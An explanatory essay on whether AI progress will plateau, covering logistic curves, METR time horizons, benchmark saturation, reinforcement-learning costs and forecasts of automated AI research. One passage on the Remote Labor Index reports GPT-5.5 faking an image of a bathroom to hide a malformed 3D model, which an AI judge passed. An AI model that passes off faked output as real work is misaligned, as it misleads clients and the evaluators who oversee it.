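# Will rapid progress in AI level off? The logistic-ceiling question and the evidence from task length, automated research, prices and robotics

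## Logistic curves, exponential curves and kinds of ceiling

On several measures, the abilities of AI systems have grown roughly exponentially for years, with each doubling taking about as long as the last. The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

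No quantity in a finite world grows exponentially for ever. Bacteria in a dish run out of food, and a new product runs out of people who do not yet own one. Such growth commonly slows and levels off, so its graph looks like a stretched S. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to the upper bend of such a curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that forecasts of exponential growth shape public policy and individual choices of education and career.

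### The two curves

A quantity on an exponential curve grows by the same proportion over equal periods, so its doubling time is constant. At a continuous growth rate r, the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, or sigmoid. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it between 1838 and 1847 as a model of population growth. Its equation is

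h(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where h(t) is the level of the quantity at time t. K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The growth rate r is the rate at which the quantity grows at the very start, when the ceiling is still far away. The date t0 is the inflection point: the level then stands at exactly half the ceiling, and the absolute gain per month is at its largest. After t0 each month adds less than the month before.

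Differentiating the equation and dividing by h gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/h) · dh/dt = r(1 − h/K)

The bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. When h is 1% of K, the quantity grows at 99% of its original rate, so its growth is practically exponential. A logistic curve lies below the exponential on which it started by exactly the fraction h/K, which is 1% at one hundredth of the ceiling, 10% at one tenth, and half at the inflection point.

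The table shows what this does to a quantity that starts out with a doubling time of seven months.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Proportional growth rate | Months until the level has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 r | 7.1 |
| 10% | 0.90 r | 8.2 |
| 25% | 0.75 r | 11.1 |
| 40% | 0.60 r | 18.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 r | never |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its next doubling comes only about five weeks later than it would on an exponential curve, even though little more than three doublings remain. A delay that small is easy to miss when the data consist of a few new models a year with noisy scores.

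Early in the curve, a later inflection point (t0) can also offset a higher ceiling (K). Far below the ceiling, the equation reduces to h ≈ K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(rt), in which K and t0 appear only as a combination. If K doubles and t0 moves later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve barely changes.

A Gompertz curve is S-shaped like a logistic curve, but it isn't symmetric, because it approaches its ceiling much more gradually than it rises from its floor. Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

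### What the vertical axis measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100. If systems keep improving, their scores must therefore flatten near the top, even if the systems are improving as fast as before.

Kwa and colleagues designed their measure to address this problem. They write that models approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks ever faster, which leaves no common scale for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024). They instead measure an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure has no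 upper limit by definition, so a time horizon could rise to weeks or years.

A measure without a built-in limit can still level off. Ge and colleagues accept that the time horizon can grow without bound, but they still fit a logistic curve to it. A plateau in the time horizon would be a finding about AI (or about the stock of test tasks, since the longest in METR's original set took people around 30 hours), whereas a plateau at 100% follows from the definition of a percentage.

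A capabilities index also avoids the 100% limit. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can still measure progress when models approach full marks on easier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The combined score hides some variation between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

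The top score on this index has risen linearly since September 2024. This is consistent with the exponential growth METR finds in time horizons if each index point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in time horizon. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the measure, so any such claim should specify it.

### The ceiling of a test

People who say AI is hitting a ceiling may mean a ceiling on test scores, on one method of building systems, on the inputs, or on ability itself. Evidence for one of these ceilings is often poor evidence for another. Tests cause most of the confusion because their ceilings are the easiest to see.

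Epoch AI added FrontierMath Tier 4 to its mathematics benchmark in July 2025 as the hardest level. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who condensed weeks of research into a question with an answer that a computer can check. The best score at the launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI's website suggested at one point that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% that November. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 in March. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private.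 It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The curve flattens at the top because the test ran out of problems, so the flattening isn't evidence of a limit on ability. A harder test from the same organisation shows this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the specialist Thomas Bloom picked as both significant and difficult. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved only two of them, or 3%, although the model scored near the top of the easier test at practically the same time. The other four models in the trial solved none.

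A test's real ceiling can also lie below 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. If all 19 had wrong expected answers, a flawless solver would have scored only 62% on the original set, and scores would have levelled off there. Scores from before and after the repair are also not strictly comparable, so part of the steep rise in mid-2026 may come from better questions.

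A test stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach its ceiling. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives scores for five models on two science benchmarks. The scores range from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, an older set of graduate-level questions, and from 21.4% to 64.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench Science. Someone who looked only at GPQA Diamond would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

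A full score can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, says saturating it does not prove general intelligence.

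Scores that level off when plotted as percentages can still show rapid growth when plotted as odds. A score p converts into odds of p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. If the score follows a logistic curve up to 100%, its odds grow exponentially throughout. On Tier 4, where the percentage scores look like a finished S-curve, the best model's odds of a correct answer rose from about 1 to 19 in July 2025 to 40 to 1 in September 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings in fourteen months. This figure is rough because the period includes the June repair and the final odds depend on a single missed problem.

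### Methods, inputs and ability itself

The ceiling of a method is the level at which one way of building AI systems stops producing gains. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, first train a base model on enormous amounts of text and other data. They then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Every attempt needs a score, so reinforcement learning works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, such as writing code that comes with tests or writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which it had trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering.

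Ge and colleagues use this history to show how several ceilings can hide inside one exponential. In their model, overall ability is the product of separate technologies, such as the base model and reasoning, and each technology follows its own logistic curve. When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. For two technologies the total rate is

r1(1 − h1/K1) + r2(1 − h2/K2)

As the first technology nears its ceiling, its term shrinks towards zero, but the second can keep the total growing. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows as each curve levels off, and ends after the last one does. On this picture, growth stays exponential only while new methods keep arriving.

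Epoch AI's index is consistent with the idea that a new method can change the pace of progress. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But we can't tell from the faster rise how much more progress reasoning will bring, and Ge and colleagues themselves say that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

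Inputs can run short while a method still works. The main ones are compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training and running a model), data and money. In the Erdős trial, Epoch AI allowed $300 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It solved three more in further runs with bigger budgets, repeated attempts and some changes to the set-up, and every successful attempt on those three cost more than $300. The spending cap therefore explains part of the model's apparent limit, but the remaining 63 problems stayed unsolved even though the whole effort used over $220,000 of compute, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original trial. The larger question is about the inputs to training, because a method that still responds to more compute will deliver slower gains once developers can no longer expand the supply as fast as before.

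The ceiling of ability itself is the level that no system could pass, whatever its method and however large its inputs. Some tasks have a known ceiling, such as perfect play in noughts and crosses or an expected accuracy of 50% in predicting fair coin tosses. Nobody has found the ceiling for proving theorems, writing software or running a laboratory, and a saturated benchmark does not help to find it.

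### When, and at what level

Both sides agree that growth must slow eventually, so asking whether AI progress is exponential or logistic settles very little. They disagree about when it will slow and at what level it will stop. On a logistic curve, given the present level and the initial growth rate, a higher ceiling means a later slowdown. Suppose, in round figures, that the best system has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and that growth began with a doubling time of seven months. If the ceiling is four times the present level, the inflection point is eleven months away, at a horizon of two working days, and the curve levels off at four working days. If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, the inflection point is nearly six years away, at a horizon of about two working years. Today's growth rate would be 75% of the original rate in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

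For a measure with no built-in limit, the question is when the doubling time will start to lengthen permanently and how far above today's level the curve will flatten.

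## The case that a ceiling is near

The best-known holder of this view is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, cannot become generally intelligent just by growing larger. Others, including Ge and colleagues, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and an expert panel at Stanford University, reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Their case has five premises: technologies level off, one technique produced most of the recent gains, those gains are concentrated in tasks that a computer can check, each further step costs several times as much as the last, and reliability lags behind the headline figures. Each premise needs a further assumption to show that the ceiling will come early rather than eventually.

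### Technologies level off

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a parable about airliners from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing began to develop the 747 in about 1965, airliners had been getting faster and larger for many years, and some people thought commercial space travel was around the corner. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary and put its main effort into a supersonic airliner, which it never finished. Today's airliners fly no faster than the 747.

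In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 post, Marcus calls extending such trends the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until college. He takes the same view of scaling laws, the regular improvements developers see when they add compute and data. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as calling them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But Moore's Law held for around half a century, so the comparison gives no reason to expect an early end.

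Airliners stopped getting faster because drag and fuel use rise steeply near the speed of sound, which was just above the speed they had already reached. The premise would imply an early ceiling for AI if someone identified a similar barrier just above the present level. Marcus lists candidates, including shortages of energy and chips, methods that work only on formal problems, and faults such as hallucination (the confident invention of falsehoods) that current approaches may be unable to fix. He says only that these might stop progress. The closest reply, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that something will stop the growth, but the plateau may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

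### One technique supplied the recent gains

The model of Ge and colleagues, in which ability is the product of separate technologies, gives a reason to think that AI is closer to its plateau than the trend suggests. For a system's time horizon h, the model is:

h = γ1 · B · (1 + γ2 · R)

B is the ability of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each component contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the components because reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is useless without one.

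Ge and colleagues argue that base models improved exponentially while developers could afford to enlarge them, then levelled off as the cost became prohibitive. From late 2024, they say, training for reasoning kept overall capability growing instead. They expect the gains from reasoning to shrink too, because new technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction.

If five components grow equally steeply and reach their inflection points at equal intervals, ability first grows at about five times the rate of a single component, then four times, then three. Over a short period, each stretch looks exponential.

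Ord supports the historical part of this argument. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that recent improvement comes mainly from inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. Reasoning models use far more of it than earlier models did.

An early ceiling requires that reasoning be close to its limit and that no component of similar size arrive in time to replace it. Ge and colleagues leave the second question to specialists and concede that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade. They also admit that nobody has validated their assumption that the components multiply, and that using only two components is coarse. "Reasoning" covers new training procedures, new collections of problems and probably unpublished methods, each of which may have its own ceiling. Their forecast and METR's exponential trend stay close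 until about July 2026 and then separate, so METR's later measurements can test the forecast. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", although its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

### Gains cluster where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which favours mathematics and code. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, using an average of three hours of computing per problem, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. Marcus responded in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought), or it might combine the proof checker Lean with artificial training data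 in a way that doesn't work outside mathematics. He thought outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate. A month earlier, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he had accepted that OpenAI's new model looked like a real advance, but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Epoch AI has some evidence of such a gap from tests based on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch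 AI's capabilities index, met the standard for employees.

This premise leads to an early ceiling only if skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to other work and developers find no good way to score that other work. Even then, the ceiling would apply to the range of things AI does well, and its ability in mathematics and programming could keep improving.

The Remote Labor Index tests the first condition with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. At the index's launch, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise comes from better supporting software, and the testers allowed Fable 5 $150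 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Still, a sixfold increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to mathematics and code.

The same project better supports the sceptics' argument about scoring. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human judges and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. Its actual 3D model was malformed, but a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. Reinforcement learning with a judge that misses such fakes would reward the model for producing them.

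### Each step costs several times as much as the last

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results and finds that developers must increase reinforcement-learning compute about 10,000-fold to get the improvement that 100 times more inference compute brings. The essay version, *How well does RL scale*, derives this from scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3 show the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew about 10,000-fold. Ord's rule of thumb is that a rise from 20% to 80% takes the same increase.

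A rise from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by sixteen, or four doublings, so on Ord's figures each doubling takes about ten times as much training compute or about 3.2 times as much inference compute. He says developers could manage such increases in training compute because reinforcement learning started from a very low base, and that further ones will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

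*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog essay from spring 2026, finds a similar pattern in a set of logic puzzles. The leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt and the runner-up, GPT-5.2, $5.07, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27. Spending does not fully explain the scores, since the older o1 cost three times as much as GPT-5.1 and scored lower. The essay mainly argues that percentage scores on several benchmarks follow logistic curves, but this concerns only the ceilings of those tests.

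Research effort may also bring diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as deleting duplicate text from training data, and that each further improvement takes more work.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence publishes an assessment every five years. Its 2026 panel, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expects progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, but it did not forecast a halt. In one of its twelve takeaways, it warned that the next five years will be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues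 (Smith 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, has made a sharper case against scaling. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports her observation that Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion adjustable parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a base model predicts text, not how useful it will be. Both points weaken the case for ever larger models. But if a much smaller model does better, researchers have found a way to improve models without making them larger.

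Progress can stay exponential even if each step takes several times more compute than the last. If a developer increased its reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every year, the odds of a correct answer would double every year by Ord's figures. The ceiling is near only if budgets stop growing by the necessary factor, whether for lack of compute, data or money, and efficiency gains don't make up the difference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. A later example fits that reply. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, beat it by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT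 Work* (2026).

### Reliability and the May 2026 time-horizon graph

In May 2026 METR published a time-horizon graph on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached about sixteen hours, which alarmed many people. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, because it could do nearly all the tasks METR had prepared. Marcus answered that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, which he considers a low bar. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He added that real software engineering jobs may involve projects that last months or years.

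He also objected that the graph covers only software, so a sixteen-hour horizon does not mean that Mythos can do most things that take a person sixteen hours, or even two. His example of a shorter task was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

Marcus's remaining objection is that much of the recent advance probably comes from conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses, rather than from larger models. A harness is the program that passes information to a model and carries out the actions it requests. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that companies have relied on such software since late 2023 without admitting it. It also reports that Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026. The harness had more than 500,000 lines, and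 researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop of requests and actions.

The number of lines is a poor measure of how much ability the harness adds. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are better evidence, since the model scored far higher with OpenAI's own supporting software than with the standard set-up. In Ge and colleagues' terms, tools are another component that multiplies the rest. If Marcus is right about tools, pure scaling may have stalled while AI as a whole kept improving. He sees the tools as vindicating neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules that he has long advocated. His argument supports an early ceiling only if the gains from tools will also run out soon.

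Low reliability doesn't imply an early ceiling either, unless the time horizon at 80% success is growing more slowly than the one at 50%. If a model's 80% horizon is always a fifth of its 50% horizon, the two double at the same pace. With a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon then reaches any given length about sixteen months later than the 50% horizon does. Marcus himself describes METR's 80% graph as having the same general shape at a much lower level, which fits a constant delay of this kind. Ramez Naam instead sees a widening gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that task lengths at 80% success inside OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict.

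Marcus noted that there were no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. In a later test of spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK. A model that was equally good at every question would need to be right about 91% of the time to match that result, which gives some idea of how far models are from 95% or 99%.

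### Earlier predictions of a wall

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay he says was about the limits of pure scaling. By late 2024 people in the industry were saying similar things, and Marcus, writing in Fortune (2025), traces the first signs of this to remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen in November 2024. Willison (2024) summarises an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on the doubts at the time: no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4, and the new hope was to use more compute for inference.

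Marcus told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns", and in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* he described reasoning models as an attempt to rescue LLMs from their inherent limits. The narrow prediction, that ever larger base models would bring diminishing returns, did fairly well, since developers turned from them to reasoning. The broader expectation that ability would stall failed, as the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast with reasoning models as it did with models that lack reasoning.

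Doubts about AI progress returned in the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 improved only slightly on its predecessor's benchmark scores, and faded after Google launched Gemini 3 in November. Landymore recounts this in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* and quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who called a wall a "clear possibility" but a "minority scenario".

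Some of Marcus's more specific predictions have held up or remain open. In May 2026 he guessed that Mythos would score below 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps below 10%. The Center for AI Safety's results do not include Mythos, but Fable 5 scored 15.8%. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI would complete ten difficult tasks. On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them.

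## The cases for continued, faster or uneven growth

People who doubt that AI progress will level off soon disagree about what will happen before it does. Some expect new methods to keep replacing exhausted ones. Others expect progress to speed up, because AI systems will do the research that improves AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton University, expect AI to improve quickly at work that a computer can check, while judgement, institutions and the physical world change slowly.

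### New methods in place of exhausted ones

In his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues for continued growth. He accepts that every exponential bends eventually, but he objects to people using this truism to dismiss forecasts without saying when the bend will come.

His example of growth through several S-curves is the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then turbojets took over, and then ramjets, so the record kept rising even though each kind of engine levelled off. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. A forecaster in the 1930s who understood the limits of propellers would still have been wrong to predict that the record was about to level off, though that prediction was correct by the late 1970s.

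Growth in Ge and colleagues' model also stays exponential only while new methods keep arriving, so the pace depends on how often they arrive and how much each adds. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by 16, which is four doublings. If one arrives every 28 months, the time horizon doubles every seven months on average. If the next one takes 56 months, the average doubling time over that stretch is 14 months, even though ability has not reached a final limit. There is little history to judge this by, because Ge and colleagues identify only one handover since 2019, from larger base models to reasoning.

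Alexander also lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out, but the rates kept falling in country after country. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept projecting that the growth of solar power would level off, but the growth continued. He gives first place to Ge and colleagues, because the next model released after their analysis soon exceeded their flattening curve for METR's time horizons.

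He chose these cases to support his conclusion. He calls the list a hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids, so it contains only mistakes and doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed. Other forecasts of this kind have been right. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that processors on the existing trend would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Clock speeds stalled at just under 4 gigahertz around 2004 and have not doubled since.

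Hubbert based his ceiling on an estimate of how much oil was in the ground, and Gelsinger based his on how heat rises with clock speed, rather than on the shape of a curve. New methods later got round both limits, at least in part. Shale drilling took American oil production past its 1970 level in 2018, and chip makers put several processors on one chip. Both men were right about the limit of a particular method and its inputs, but those limits did not hold for oil production or computing as a whole.

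### A rule for trends that nobody understands

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will start to level off is to understand the process behind it. Epidemiologists can forecast an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but not why scaling laws hold or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data.

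For a forecaster who knows nothing, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted. He imagines a walker passing a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be very unlikely, but it would be likely if the last one had been ten minutes ago.

A Pareto distribution turns this into numbers. Let T be the total duration of the trend in years. In the simplest version, the chance that the trend outlasts t years is

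P(T > t) = a/t

for any t above a minimum a. If the trend has already lasted seven years, the chance that it reaches nine is (a/9)/(a/7) = 7/9. The chance that it ends within two more years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or about 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The same formula gives even odds that the trend ends within another seven years.

The result depends on how steeply the distribution P(T > t) = (a/t)^α falls. Alexander's figure assumes that α = 1, which gives a median remaining time of seven years but an infinite mean. If "on average" refers to the mean, α has to be 2, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

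The choice of start date matters more. He counts from 2019, which he admits is a somewhat arbitrary start for the "scaling era". The table shows the results for other start dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of an end within two years, α = 1 | The same, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
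| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

The last row is arguably the right one, because Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise more than twice as fast when reasoning models appeared. But the rule doesn't give the direction of the next change. Another acceleration would also count as the end of the trend, so none of the percentages is the probability of a ceiling.

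The rule also assumes that the forecaster arrives at a random moment, as the walker does at the geyser. But people began to ask about AI's ceiling because its growth had become spectacular. If booms attract the most attention near their end, the rule overestimates how long they will last.

Where the mechanisms behind a trend are known, forecasts should rely on them rather than on Lindy's Law, and Alexander agrees. He reports that forecasters who model AI in detail expect developers to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and he offers the rule to readers who distrust those models. Few forecasters know so little that they must rely on the rule alone, since chip production, power supply and company budgets are partly known. The rule is most useful against someone who says, without giving a reason, that growth is leveling off now. In *All exponentials are eventually s curves*,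 a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that forecasters on both sides should state the midpoint and maximum they expect, with error bars, or say outright that both are too far away to matter.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher median because she thought growth might have sped up recently.

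Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026) considered her earlier forecast much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to measure it.

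The 12-hour estimate alone is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is consistent with anything from almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold one. Cotra also looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The sixteen-hour estimate for Claude Mythos in May was still within her January range, with seven months of the year remaining. These results are evidence against a slowdown in early 2026, but they do not establish her new figure of 100 hours.

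Cotra also explains why time horizons might shoot up at some point. A software project that would take one person a year is mostly a bundle of smaller jobs, whereas several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If every long project can be divided like this, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

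### AI that speeds up AI research

Software engineering makes up much of AI research, so agents that can handle long software projects could also speed up the development of their successors, which could then speed up research further. If this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of each improvement, every doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic until some limit stops it.

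The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its forecasts around this loop. One of its milestones, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, three months after publishing its model, the group updated it with new METR data, and Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

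*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice the previous estimate. The author describes these guesses as unstable.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

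1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With a hundredfold speed-up of half the work, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the gain is about ninefold, and at 99% it is about fiftyfold. The part that AI can't speed up soon sets the pace, which is why it matters so much whether automation will be full or merely extensive. Full automation would remove the slow human share, but experiments would still have to wait for chips and for data from the real world.

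Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power surged, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of them. Besiroglu still expects explosive economic growth but disputes what would cause it. His objection applies more strongly to forecasts about the economy than to forecasts about AI research, which a few companies can reorganise without waiting for changes in agriculture or law.

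### Fast where a computer can check, slow elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Their argument does not depend on AI's abilities levelling off. They gained new supporters when GPT-5 disappointed many people in the summer of 2025. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they told these supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis.

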